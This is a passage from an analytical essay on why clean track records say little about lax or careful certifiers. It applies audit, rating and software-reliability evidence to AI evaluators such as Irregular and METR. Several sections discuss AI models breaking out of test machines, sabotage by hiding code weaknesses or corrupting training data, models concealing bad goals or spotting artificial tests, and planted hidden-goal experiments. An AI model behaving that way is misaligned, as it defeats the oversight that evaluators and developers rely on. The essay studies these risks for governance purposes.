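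These rules probably do more to prevent a repeat than a few lost contracts would have, because they address the fault directly and apply before anything goes wrong. An evaluator that was already careful will find them cheaper to follow than one that has to rebuild its systems. But Anthropic asked the same of every tester, so the rules did not punish Irregular in particular. They resemble the stricter European rules for medical certifiers after PIP, except that a paying client wrote these and can relax them when it needs a test done quickly.

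### METR's stolen access key

Another AI evaluator, METR, also had security failures that year and handled them more openly. On 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker had stolen a key that gave access to publicly available AI models. Over three weeks, the attacker used credits worth about $600,000. A developer had given METR the credits for free, so its staff saw no growing bill to alert them, and they were used to running tests that consumed large amounts of computing.

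In May, attackers probed METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed a tool that could have revealed unpublished test data, including some sensitive material. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR believes the attackers obtained none of this data.

METR does not seem to have lost access to developers because of the disclosure. On 9 September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate the four incidents in Irregular's tests, with access to staff and confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also relied on extensive access to the company.

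Anthropic may have known about METR's problems well before the public did. METR had informed the developer whose credits the attacker used. It also showed its post to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes in response. So by the time developers were judging METR, it had already explained its mistakes to at least some of them and begun to correct the problems.

METR explained what it had failed to notice and why, while Irregular held back until most of its affected clients had spoken. Both kept working with leading developers. Two cases are too little evidence that developers do not care about candour, particularly since METR's failures harmed no outside organisation as far as anyone knows. METR could also be candid more easily, because its account embarrassed mainly itself, whereas a full account from Irregular would have exposed Google.

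### Keeping a supplier that fixed its fault

Irregular's clients may simply have made a sensible decision. The company disabled the faulty test, warned other developers quickly and helped them investigate. It says it is adding several layers of checks and a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. After the public embarrassment, it may well be safer than a competitor that has never searched its own records. In Klein and Leffler's model, customers leave forever after one deception, but nobody has shown that Irregular deceived its clients about the internet connection. If developers dropped every supplier after one mistake, they would soon have none left.

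The developers may have had few alternatives. Four fierce competitors were sharing one evaluator, which suggests that few others could do the same work at the same speed. A developer looking for an evaluator with a spotless record would not have found one easily that summer either, because the UK AI Security Institute and METR were both dealing with incidents of their own. Clients of the large accounting firms often stay after a scandal for similar reasons.

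The failure was also in containing the test, not in assessing the model. Developers pay Irregular to measure hacking ability, and no one has shown that it called a dangerous model safe. A client could reasonably forgive a badly sealed test but still intend to leave an evaluator whose conclusions were wrong. One case of limited harm cannot show what developers would do after a wrong assessment.

Still, Irregular fixed the fault only when a client found it. If the first known incident came early in January, the fix came at least six months later. Some of the time pressure that Lahav mentioned may also have come from clients that wanted results within days. A developer that contributed to a mistake by rushing its evaluator has a reason to forgive it that has little to do with the evaluator's quality.

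Even if each client was right to stay, their staying is a weak warning to other evaluators. If an auditor loses almost no rents when outsiders blame it, it gains by saving effort, even when it is certain to be found out. Irregular did have to spend time and money on its investigation and new controls. The organisations whose systems the models entered also had costs, but they couldn't take their business elsewhere because they had never been Irregular's clients.

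## Why lax and careful certifiers look alike before a disaster

Irregular had no publicly known failures until July 2026, although its test machines had an open internet connection for months before then. TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP for more than 12 years before anyone outside PIP discovered that it was using the wrong gel. Careful certifiers usually have clean records like these, but when failures are rare, most lax ones do too.

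### What ten clean years are worth

Suppose that anything a lax certifier approves has a 1% chance of failing in any given year, and anything a careful certifier approves has a 0.1% chance. Call one approval in force for one year a certificate-year. An outsider who has no idea whether a certifier is lax or careful starts with even odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives

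new odds of careful to lax = old odds × (chance of the record if careful ÷ chance of the record if lax)

A careful certifier has a 0.999 probability of getting through one certificate-year without a failure, and a lax one has a 0.99 probability. The ratio is 1.0091, so a clean certificate-year raises the odds that a certifier is careful by less than 1%. If failures are independent, ten clean certificate-years multiply those odds by 1.0091^10, or about 1.095. Starting from even odds, that raises the probability that the certifier is careful from 50% to 52%.

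To be 95% sure that the certifier is careful, the outsider needs odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds takes about 325 clean certificate-years (ln 19 ÷ ln 1.0091).

| Certificate-years | Chance of no failure if careful | Chance of no failure if lax | Probability of careful after a clean record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 50.2% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% | 52.3% |
| 100 | 90.5% | 36.6% | 71.2% |
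| 325 | 72.2% | 3.8% | 95.0% |

A failure changes the odds much faster. It is ten times as likely under a lax certifier (1% against 0.1%), so a single failure moves even odds to 10:1 in favour of lax, but only after the dam has collapsed. If the failure follows 325 clean certificate-years, the odds in favour of careful fall only from 19:1 to 1.9:1, and the outsider should still think the certifier is probably careful. Even a careful certifier has a 28% chance of at least one failure over that many certificate-years.

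To be 95% sure that a certifier is careful, the outsider needs 325 clean certificate-years. That number depends almost entirely on how often lax work fails. It would fall only to 293 if careful certifiers never made a mistake, but it would rise to about 32,700 if both lax and careful work failed a hundred times less often.

### The rule of three

Medical researchers have the same problem when a trial finds no cases of a feared side effect. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical note for surgeons, recommends a rule from the statistician Hanley's 1983 paper "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" Under this rule, if none of n patients suffered the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n.

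The rule comes from finding the largest probability p that would still give a clean result at least 5% of the time. The chance of no events among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. After 300 operations without a death, a surgeon can say that the death rate is probably below 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 operations without a death.

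A certifier with ten clean certificate-years has an upper limit of about 26% a year, but this is not an estimate of its failure rate, and nobody believes that a quarter of certified dams collapse each year. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, warns that the rule can make a side effect nobody has seen look more common than it is. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, argue that prior knowledge is especially valuable when nothing has gone wrong yet, because different ways of representing ignorance can lead to conflicting advice. An outsider's opinion of a certifier with a short clean record will therefore depend mostly on what the outsider believed beforehand.

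### A hundred clients or four

A certifier with 100 clients, each holding one certificate, accumulates 325 certificate-years in three and a quarter years. A certifier with four clients, roughly the number of large AI developers that were using Irregular, needs 81 years. A market can therefore learn quite quickly which lift or boiler inspectors are careful, provided that failures are visible, but it would take decades to learn the same about an AI evaluator.

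This calculation also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose all of a lax certifier's approvals rest on the same flawed test, and the conditions that would expose the flaw have a 1% chance of arising each year. Each approval still has a 1% chance of failing in a year, but they all fail together or not at all. If a careful certifier's rarer failures also come all at once, a clean year with 100 clients is no stronger evidence than a clean year with one, and the outsider again has to wait 325 years. Highly rated mortgage securities had an excellent record for decades before a national housing crash hit them all at once.

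If half of the risk is shared and half is independent, the wait is about six and a half years. But nearly all of what the outsider learns in that time concerns the independent failures. Those clean years provide very little evidence about the shared flaw, which could cause far more damage.

AI models probably share many of the same risks, because an evaluator uses similar tests on all of them, developers train them in similar ways, and every copy of a model has the same weights. Counting each copy or new version as a separate success would greatly exaggerate the evidence that the evaluator is careful.

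A second opinion helps less than it should for a related reason. Two AI evaluators who approve the same model may have missed the same thing. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which different teams wrote their own versions of the same program so that one could catch another's mistakes. Reliability improved, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently, partly because an input that one team's program gets wrong is likely to be hard for the others too.

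### Software that must almost never fail

Littlewood and Strigini asked whether anyone could show that a complex computer system was safe enough before people relied on it. Their best-known example is the requirement that critical systems in airliners have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

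They considered an observer who knows nothing in advance about the failure rate and has watched the system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will run for another t hours is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a system run for some time without failure should expect an even chance that it will run that long again. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another million is only 0.1%. To expect an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first see a billion, which would take one machine about 114,000 years. To be confident sooner, the observer needs some other reason to trust the system from the start.

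Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command and control system, a nearly twelvefold increase in total testing time raised the estimated time between failures less than fourfold. In other data on large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini show how much confidence a developer's past successes justify in its next system. If a method has succeeded in all n of its uses, and the observer began with no opinion about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). By this formula, a certifier whose first ten approvals were all sound has a 92% chance that the next will be sound too. To reach 99.9%, the certifier would need 998 sound approvals in a row. Somebody would also have to know that each one was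 sound, because an unsound approval may not have led to a disaster yet.

Even this assumes that the next product resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are. The same doubt arises with AI models. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was similar enough to Opus 4.5 that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR replied that the changes between them were plausibly too large for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong assurance about Opus 4.6.

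According to Littlewood and Strigini, combining a good track record with a long test without failures helps, but not dramatically. One alternative is to avoid needing such high reliability. When they wrote, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant needed other protection as well. For AI, this would mean safeguards that still work if the evaluator is wrong about the model.

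Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) found in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their basic message still held. Faster computers allowed much longer simulated tests, but this made it more important for the simulation to be realistic and for the software that checked the results to be trustworthy.

### Fund managers who imitate skill

A careless certifier may have a clean record by luck, but some people can manufacture one. In *The Hedge Fund Game*, Foster and Young (2007) studied investment managers who earn a bonus for beating a benchmark, such as the return on government bonds, and do not have to reveal how they did it. They proved that a manager with no skill can copy the returns of any skilled manager for a long time without knowing the skilled manager's strategy.

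The unskilled manager puts the fund in the benchmark asset and sells options that pay out only if something unlikely happens, such as a stock market crash. In most years there is no crash, so the manager keeps what buyers paid for the options and the fund seems to have beaten the benchmark. When a crash comes, the fund loses everything.

To beat the benchmark by 10% in a year, the manager has to accept at most a 9.1% chance of ruin (1 − 1/1.1). The fund grows by a factor of 1.1 with probability 1/1.1, so on average it gains nothing over the benchmark. But the manager has a 38.6% chance (1/1.1¹⁰) of producing ten such years in a row, and until the crash the results are identical to a skilled manager's. Foster and Young calculate that with a $100 million fund, a 5% return on safe bonds and typical fees, the unskilled manager can expect to earn more than $40 million over the ten years.

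A lax certifier has an easier job than the fund manager, who has to produce impressive results every year, because the certifier only needs nothing to go wrong. In the earlier example, a lax certifier with one client has a 90% chance of ten clean years without deceiving anyone. It may not even know that it is lax. Foster and Young say that it makes little difference to investors whether the manager is a fraud or sincerely mistakes luck for talent.

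Foster and Young show that making managers put down a deposit, which they lose if the fund collapses, also fails, because any penalty that keeps out unskilled managers keeps out skilled ones as well. Suppose the deposit is 10 and the bonus is due after ten years of beating the benchmark by 10% a year. A skilled manager could gain an extra 15.9 by investing the deposit privately, and so will accept the contract only if the bonus is larger than that. An unskilled manager has a 38.6% chance of winning the bonus and a 61.4% chance of losing the deposit, so the contract is worth accepting above the same threshold of 15.9.

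This part of the argument does not apply to certifiers. A skilled investor gives up high returns by leaving money in a deposit, but skill at inspecting dams does not help a certifier earn more on savings. So a large enough deposit could deter lax certifiers without driving away careful ones.

The problem with track records does carry over. The published version of the work, *Gaming performance fees by portfolio managers* (2010), concludes that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers using their past returns alone. Postponing bonuses or taking them back later does not solve the problem unless investors can also see the managers' positions and strategies. *Rewarding Trading Skills Without Inducing Gambling* is more optimistic. For managers who may take hidden risks instead of using their real skills, it proposes long-term contracts whose payment dates depend on the manager's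 performance so far. For a certifier with one client, however, even a ten-year delay in payment would catch a lax approval less than 10% of the time.

### The cheaper certifier with the same record

If clients cannot tell lax certifiers from careful ones, lax certifiers have an advantage because their work costs less. Suppose, as in the earlier audit example, that careful work costs 100 and the minimum the law requires costs 60. A lax certifier can charge 90 and keep 30, while a careful one would lose 10 at that price. After ten certificate-years, 99% of careful certifiers and 90% of lax ones have clean records, so a client that picks the cheapest certifier with a clean record will usually get a lax one.

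Some clients would choose the lax certifier even if they knew which was which. Careful certification lowers the risk of failure by 0.9 percentage points a year. If a failure would cost the client 1,000 and everyone else 99,000, this reduction is worth 9 a year to the client and 891 to everyone else. A client that considers only its own losses will not pay an extra 10 for careful certification.

Foster and Young warn that unskilled managers could crowd into the hedge fund business until so many funds collapse that investors give up on all of them. Careful certifiers could suffer in the same way, losing clients to cheaper competitors and then sharing the blame for those competitors' failures.

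Growth can expose a lax certifier if failures are independent and easy to see. One that wins 100 clients with low prices has a 63% chance of at least one failure in the first year, so clients can learn to avoid it before it has certified thousands of products. But if it has only four clients, or if its approvals will all fail together, it can keep its prices low and appear reliable for decades, unless smaller defects come to light first.

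### Weeks without a major incident

In early 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it considered several of the report's arguments weak. METR also said it would have been less confident if the model had not been in public use for weeks "without major incidents or dramatic new capability demonstrations".

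This clean record was the model's, not a certifier's, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose people had used the model in a million separate sessions without a serious incident. By the rule of three, the chance of such an incident is probably below three in a million per session. A harm that occurred once in 100,000 sessions should have happened about ten times by then, so it would almost certainly have appeared. METR was therefore right to count the record as evidence against common and visible harms.

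The record is much weaker evidence about catastrophes. A rate of three in a million still allows for 300 incidents over the next 100 million sessions, and one is enough for a catastrophe. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1% chance. If a certifier initially thinks a model is equally likely to be either one, four weeks without a catastrophe raise the probability that it is the safer model to only 50.02%.

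Sabotage is also unlikely to show up within weeks. Anthropic's report covers several ways a model could prepare a later catastrophe, including hiding weaknesses in code and corrupting the training data of future models. If Opus 4.6 had done either in February, the public record in March would have looked the same. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they followed and for how long. Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Code, its programming tool, covered only about 10% of use, and METR recommended raising this to nearly 100%. If sessions are picked at random, monitoring 10% of them has a 35% chance of missing every one of ten separate incidents.

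Even a dramatic incident can take months to surface, like the January break-in during Irregular's tests that Anthropic found only in August.

METR most doubted Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and marked its own view of the claim as "uncertain". The weeks without incident do little to resolve this, because a model that could behave well throughout those tests could probably also behave well in public for a month. They do make it less likely that Opus 4.6 has bad goals and hides them poorly, since millions of users would have given it many chances to reveal them.

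The absence of dramatic new capabilities is better evidence. Many people try to get the most out of a new model and are eager to publicise what they achieve, so an important new ability would probably become known quickly. METR (2026) used this kind of evidence again in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. One company might keep such an achievement secret, but it is less likely that every user would.

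In both reviews, METR relied on more than the clean record, and it disclosed how the record had influenced it. But the record is much better evidence of what Opus 4.6 could do than of what it might do on rare occasions.

### Experts who can look at the methods

One could object that experts can identify lax certifiers before a disaster by examining their work. An engineer can read another engineer's calculations and see that the method is wrong, and experts can examine an AI evaluator's tests in the same way.

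An expert review of a certifier's methods does not have to be very accurate to be more informative than a long clean record. If reviewers approve a careful certifier's methods 90% of the time and a lax one's 30% of the time, their approval triples the odds that the certifier is careful, which raises even odds to a 75% probability. An outsider would need about 121 clean certificate-years to learn as much from outcomes.

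METR's review of Anthropic shows that an expert can find reasons to doubt a company's claim without waiting for a disaster. Anthropic based its claim about the limits of Opus 4.6 mainly on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. METR pointed out that five of the 16 had originally said this was likely or already possible. They changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought they might have felt pressure to do so.

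But experts also need evidence about which methods work, and safety engineering has surprisingly little. In their later article, Littlewood and Strigini complained that the industry had spent 20 years recommending good practices without collecting much hard evidence of how well they worked. They wrote that even specialists who use the main international standard for safety-critical systems disagree about how reliable a system built to that standard is. Without such evidence, experts may all approve methods with the same hidden flaw. One possible flaw of this kind in AI testing is that models can often recognise an artificial test. METR thought that this made some of Anthropic's results not very informative without further investigation.

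The experts also need access to the evaluator's methods. Developers see some of these methods because they commission the tests and have records of what their models did. Competitors and independent researchers usually see only what the evaluator publishes. Evaluators can have good reasons to withhold details, since a developer could train a model to pass a test if it knew them. METR advised Anthropic to keep some of its own tests completely separate from any work on improving the model.

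For its review of the sabotage report, METR saw the five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR published two versions of the review, with a list of the objections it had dropped, so outsiders can check much of its reasoning, but they have to trust METR where private information from Anthropic settled an objection.

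METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* came from a more independent arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information, and none of them could veto the public report. But they could remove confidential details, and any company could withdraw without the public being told. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the companies affected the project's design and some of its judgements. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment.

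Companies' right to withdraw without public notice creates the same difficulty as Vale's freedom to replace its certifiers. Four companies appear in the report, and a reader cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left.

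## When small defects are published before any disaster

In the earlier example, a certifier with one client needed 325 clean years to convince an outsider that it was careful, because only a disaster could show that it was not. The best remedy is for somebody to find and publish smaller faults, which are far more common. Suppose an inspector would find a serious fault in 30% of a lax auditor's files and in 10% of a careful auditor's. If the first 12 files are clean, an outsider who began with even odds can be 95% sure that the auditor is careful. An inspector can read 12 files within a year, so outsiders can get this evidence without anyone losing money first.

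The United States has had such an inspector since 2004, when the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) began inspecting audit firms. Congress created the board in 2002, after Enron and the telephone company WorldCom collapsed.

### What inspectors read and what outsiders see

The PCAOB inspects firms with 100 or more public clients every year, and smaller firms at least once every three years. In 2024 its staff reviewed more than 900 audits by over 230 firms, according to its *Investor Bulletin* (2025). Inspectors choose areas that are complex, risky or often badly audited, read the auditor's working papers and question the people who did the work, but they do not repeat the audit.

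Each public report gives the number of inspected audits with serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditor signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. The report does not name the clients. A deficient audit may still have reached the right opinion, since the accounts could have been accurate.

Criticisms of a firm's quality controls go into a second part of the report, which stays secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. Outsiders may therefore see the findings that matter most for the firm as a whole very late or never. In October 2011 the PCAOB released criticisms of Deloitte from a 2007 inspection, according to Treasury & Risk's *PCAOB Faults Deloitte on Audits* (2011).

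The latest results for the six largest firms come from Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (2026).

| Audit firm | Deficient audits, 2024 inspections | Deficient audits, 2025 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 9 of 63 | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 13 of 64 | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 10 of 64 | 6 of 64 |
| Grant Thornton | 13 of 27 | 9 of 27 |
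| BDO USA | 18 of 30 | 10 of 29 |

Inspectors look for difficult audits, so these shares do not apply to all of a firm's work. But inspections find enough faults to compare firms, which is rarely true of bankruptcies. If EY and Deloitte had been equally good in 2024, a gap as wide as 18 to 9 would arise by chance less than one time in ten.

### Which auditors lose clients after a bad report

Brian Daugherty, an accounting researcher, told Compliance Week that audit firms with deficient reports were more likely to lose their public clients, and that the smallest firms, which typically had only one, were hit hardest. Only 12% of the companies that left such a firm chose another with a deficient report. Large multinationals have fewer auditors to choose from, so the biggest audit firms mostly kept their clients.

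Outside the United States, the PCAOB inspects only auditors of US-listed companies. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) compares these auditors with uninspected competitors in the same country. Inspected auditors gained 4% to 6% of market share from their competitors after the PCAOB published its reports. The gain was significantly smaller for auditors with many deficient audits, so clients seem to have valued both the inspection and a good result. Investors also seem to value inspections. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2019) finds that share prices respond more strongly to companies' earnings news once public oversight of their auditors begins.

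The PCAOB first disciplined a Big Four firm in December 2007, when it censured Deloitte, fined it $1 million and barred a former partner from audit work for at least two years (Hamilton 2007, *PCAOB Censures Big Four Audit Firm for First Time*). Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015), in *Did the 2007 PCAOB Disciplinary Order against Deloitte Impose Actual Costs*, compared Deloitte with the other three firms over the next three years. Deloitte became less able to keep and attract clients, and its audit fees grew more slowly.

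This is cleaner evidence of a reputational penalty than Andersen's collapse, because a $1 million fine gave nobody reason to fear that Deloitte would close or be unable to pay damages. But Boone and his colleagues found little or no sign that Deloitte's audits differed in quality from its rivals', before or after the order. Researchers can only measure audit quality indirectly, so they may have missed a difference. If there was none, clients punished Deloitte for a fault that its other audits did not have.

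*Audit Market Response to PCAOB Censures of US Big 4 Firms* (2018) found that the bad reaction from investors and audit committees had disappeared by the time the PCAOB censured EY in 2012 and Deloitte again in 2013. The study's explanation is that they had learned to treat such orders as isolated lapses. They may also have noticed that no large firm had a clean record, since the SEC took 13 enforcement actions against the four firms between 2004 and 2015. Without a reaction from clients, the orders cost the firms almost nothing. The largest PCAOB fine in these cases was $2 million, and the study puts each firm's revenue at $20 billion a year, or more than $2 million an hour.

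### Bad press and extra effort

Newspapers also publish auditors' faults, and the Big Four appear to respond. *Do Audit Firms Care about Media Coverage?* (Cowle, Rawson and Rowe, 2020) examines 4,253 negative articles about the four firms from 2004 to 2019. After stories about matters such as fraud and restatements, the firms charged higher fees and took longer to finish their audits, which the researchers interpret as extra care. The effect was stronger for clients with problems like those in the news, and competitors that had not received the bad press also responded.

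Cowle said in the University of Arkansas' *Walton College's Liz Cowle Discusses Tracking 'Big 4' Auditing Firms' Response* that audit fees rose by up to 3.5% for every 5% increase in negative news, about as much as after bad PCAOB findings. That rate cannot hold for large increases, because doubling the negative news would then raise fees by more than 60%. Part of the rise may be a charge for risk. But the researchers also found better audit outcomes the following year, which higher fees alone would not produce.

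They also found that bad press made it harder for the firms to keep and attract clients. This is difficult to reconcile with the study of 110 damaging events, which found only negligible losses. Either way, the firms seem to care more about bad press than their likely losses would justify. One partner told the researchers that no audit firm wants to be on the front page of The Wall Street Journal.

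But when the bad news was unrelated to audit opinions, the firms cut their fees and finished sooner, perhaps to keep clients happy at a difficult time. An auditor that cares about its reputation therefore does not necessarily audit more carefully after every embarrassment.

Auditors can also lose business by publishing their clients' small faults. When an American auditor finds serious weaknesses in a company's checks on its own accounts, it issues an adverse opinion on those checks. Colorado State University's *Auditors’ leniency may be tied to firm growth, research suggests* describes another study by Cowle and a colleague, which linked such opinions to 2.8% lower growth in an audit firm's client list and 4.2% lower fees. The client pays the auditor and decides whether to rehire it, although early warnings are most useful to the public that relies on the accounts.

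### Better scores without better audits

KPMG had the strongest reason to improve its inspection results in 2014, when the PCAOB found deficiencies in 54% of the audits it examined. KPMG hired more staff for its national office, set up extra checks on how its auditors assessed banks' bad loans, and began rewarding teams for clean inspections. It also hired people from the PCAOB and paid consultants to predict which audits inspectors would choose.

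*Economic Consequences of Auditor Reputation Loss*, by McKenna, Pevzner and colleagues, describes how KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect from 2015 to 2017, which allowed its teams to alter their working papers in advance. After a whistleblower came forward, six people left the firm in April 2017, including the head of its American audit practice and the partner responsible for audit quality. Even if the extra work improved the selected audits, the inspection results were no longer much evidence of the quality of KPMG's other audits.

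The scandal involved KPMG's own conduct rather than a client's fraud, but its clients as a group were no more likely to leave in the next two years. McKenna and colleagues used the trial record to identify the clients on the leaked lists, and found that these clients did leave more often and paid KPMG less for non-audit services. At the banks on the lists, provisions for bad loans became a worse guide to later losses than at banks with other large auditors. Clients may have worried more about their own names appearing in court than about the cheating.

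Inspection results also become less informative if the inspectors grow lenient. The Big Four's overall deficiency rate fell from 20% in the 2024 inspections to 8% in 2025. EY attributes its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, a lawyer who worked at the PCAOB for 12 years, is doubtful. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14% to 17%, and that such a large fall had a 1 in 14,000 chance of happening at random.

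By then the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The four reports were dated over a span of nine weeks, whereas the previous year's all had the same date. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but admits this is speculation. The audits may really have improved. Outsiders cannot tell, because the draft reports are secret by law.

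The PCAOB plans to focus more on firms' quality controls and less on what its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, calls "a handful of audits in isolation" (CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*). This could bring inspectors closer to the causes of large failures. But under current law, criticisms of quality controls stay secret if the firm fixes the problems in time, so the public might learn less.

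### Tidy files and large frauds

Publishing small faults helps to prevent disasters only if the same carelessness causes both. Suppose two auditors each have a client that reports €100 million in a foreign bank. The first writes to an address supplied by the client, receives a signed confirmation and files it correctly. The second finds the bank's phone number independently and calls to check the balance, but forgets to record the call. An inspector would pass the first auditor and criticise the second, even though only the second is likely to find out if the money does not exist.

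If auditors with tidy files miss large frauds as often as untidy ones do, inspecting more files will not help outsiders predict the next disaster. It may even do harm, because an auditor has limited time and, if clients leave over missing paperwork, will spend more of it on paperwork and less on questioning the client. The 2018 study of PCAOB censures cites an investor's view that auditors, fearing the PCAOB, did and documented extra work to show compliance rather than to improve the audit.

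The condition seems to hold better for small audit firms. According to research cited in the same study, PCAOB reports can be used to tell good small auditors from bad ones. After criticism, small auditors became more likely to warn that a struggling client might not survive, which takes judgement and some courage. The threat of inspections also drove nearly half of small auditors out of auditing public companies.

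The evidence is weaker for the largest firms, whose measured quality did not change after the later censures. In Germany, EY's inspection results were similar to its competitors', even though it had failed to notice the money missing from Wirecard's accounts.

### Small faults that an AI evaluator could reveal

A second team could repeat an AI evaluator's test. Irregular reported that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges. If chance affected each challenge separately, two equally good teams would usually get results within about 20 of each other. If a second team had got the model to solve 120, it would have shown that Irregular had underestimated the model, and it would have done so before anyone misused it. METR partly repeated an evaluation in 2026, when it used its own tests to check Anthropic's claims about Opus 4.6. But a full repeat requires the same challenges and the same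 access to the model, which evaluators and developers usually don't share.

Planted faults come closest to meeting the condition, because they can resemble the disaster that people fear. A developer could train a model to hide a dangerous ability and then see whether the evaluator finds it. If a careful evaluator finds 90% of such faults and a lax one finds 50%, five finds in a row would raise the probability that an evaluator is careful from 50% to about 95%. In a similar experiment in 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden goal and asked four teams of researchers to investigate. Three discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could use the model but not look inside it, did not. A regular examination of evaluators, unlike this experiment, would have to be secret, because an evaluator that knew which model contained the fault could assign its best people to it, much as KPMG prepared the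 audits on its lists. It would also reveal only the weaknesses that somebody had thought to test.

Published transcripts would let outsiders look for faults themselves. Anthropic found break-ins within about a day of searching its own records, but the public mostly sees summaries. Full transcripts of hacking tests could help attackers, and developers could train models on them. An evaluator could still publish a random sample after retiring a test, if someone else chose the sample.

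Users sometimes discover an ability or weakness that an evaluation missed, without the evaluator having to arrange or pay for the search. But it is hard to tell whether the evaluator is to blame, because better tools may have since enabled the model to do something it could not do when tested. Evaluators would need to state in advance what they expect a model to be unable to do, with which tools and for how long.

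Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a body modelled on the PCAOB to oversee AI auditors. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to pay for published assessments of audit quality, and rules to stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. These were still recommendations in January 2026. Their scale of assurance has four levels, and the best current practice reaches only the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on information from the company.

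Such a body could sample individual test runs rather than whole audits. It could not inspect 64 audits a year at an evaluator with four clients, but one evaluation by Irregular contains thousands of runs. Checking a few of Irregular's test machines for an open internet connection might have exposed the fault months before Anthropic found it.

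## How large the reputational bond is beside the harm

Planted faults and published test records would make a lax AI evaluator easier to catch. But even an evaluator certain to be caught weighs only its own losses, which may be a tiny fraction of the damage.

### One dollar for every $10,000

Society should want an auditor to take a precaution whenever

c ≤ d × H

where H is the harm that a failure would do to everyone. An auditor guided only by its reputation takes the precaution if c ≤ d × a × L. For every dollar that would be worth spending on care, it is therefore willing to spend a × L ÷ H.

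Suppose an AI evaluator has $100 million to lose, a failure would cause $1 trillion of harm, and outsiders are certain to blame the evaluator. The evaluator will then spend at most $1 for every $10,000 of expected harm it prevents. If another round of tests costs $5 million and cuts the chance of the failure from 0.2% to 0.1%, the tests prevent $1 billion of expected harm, 200 times what they cost. But they save the evaluator only $100,000 in expected losses, so it skips them. If outsiders would blame it only half the time, it would spend at most $50,000 on the tests.

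A low ratio leads to laxity only when careful work is expensive. If the tests cost just $20,000, the evaluator would run them out of self-interest.

The client could pay for the tests, since an AI developer usually has far more to lose than its evaluator. A developer worth $500 billion that expected the failure to ruin it, and knew how much the tests would reduce the risk, would value them at $500 million. But it would refuse to pay even $5 million if it thought the reduction was less than a hundredth of its true size. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that the AI company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates such risks. The client's large stake therefore helps little when the client is too optimistic, which is when an evaluator is most useful to the public.

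### Five auditors and what they could miss

Nobody publishes the value of an auditor's reputation, so the bonds in the table below are rough estimates. They are deliberately high because they include income that an auditor might keep after a scandal or could earn without being trusted.

EY's worldwide revenue from all its services was $57 billion (Bramwell, 2026). The estimate of its reputational bond assumes that a tenth of this is rent that will continue forever, discounted at 5%. For the rating agency Moody's, the estimate is its market value. Moody's had 177.5 million shares at the end of 2025 and had recently bought some back at an average of about $486 each (Moody's, 2026). TÜV Rheinland reported an operating profit of €242 million for 2025, and the estimate treats all of it as permanent rent.

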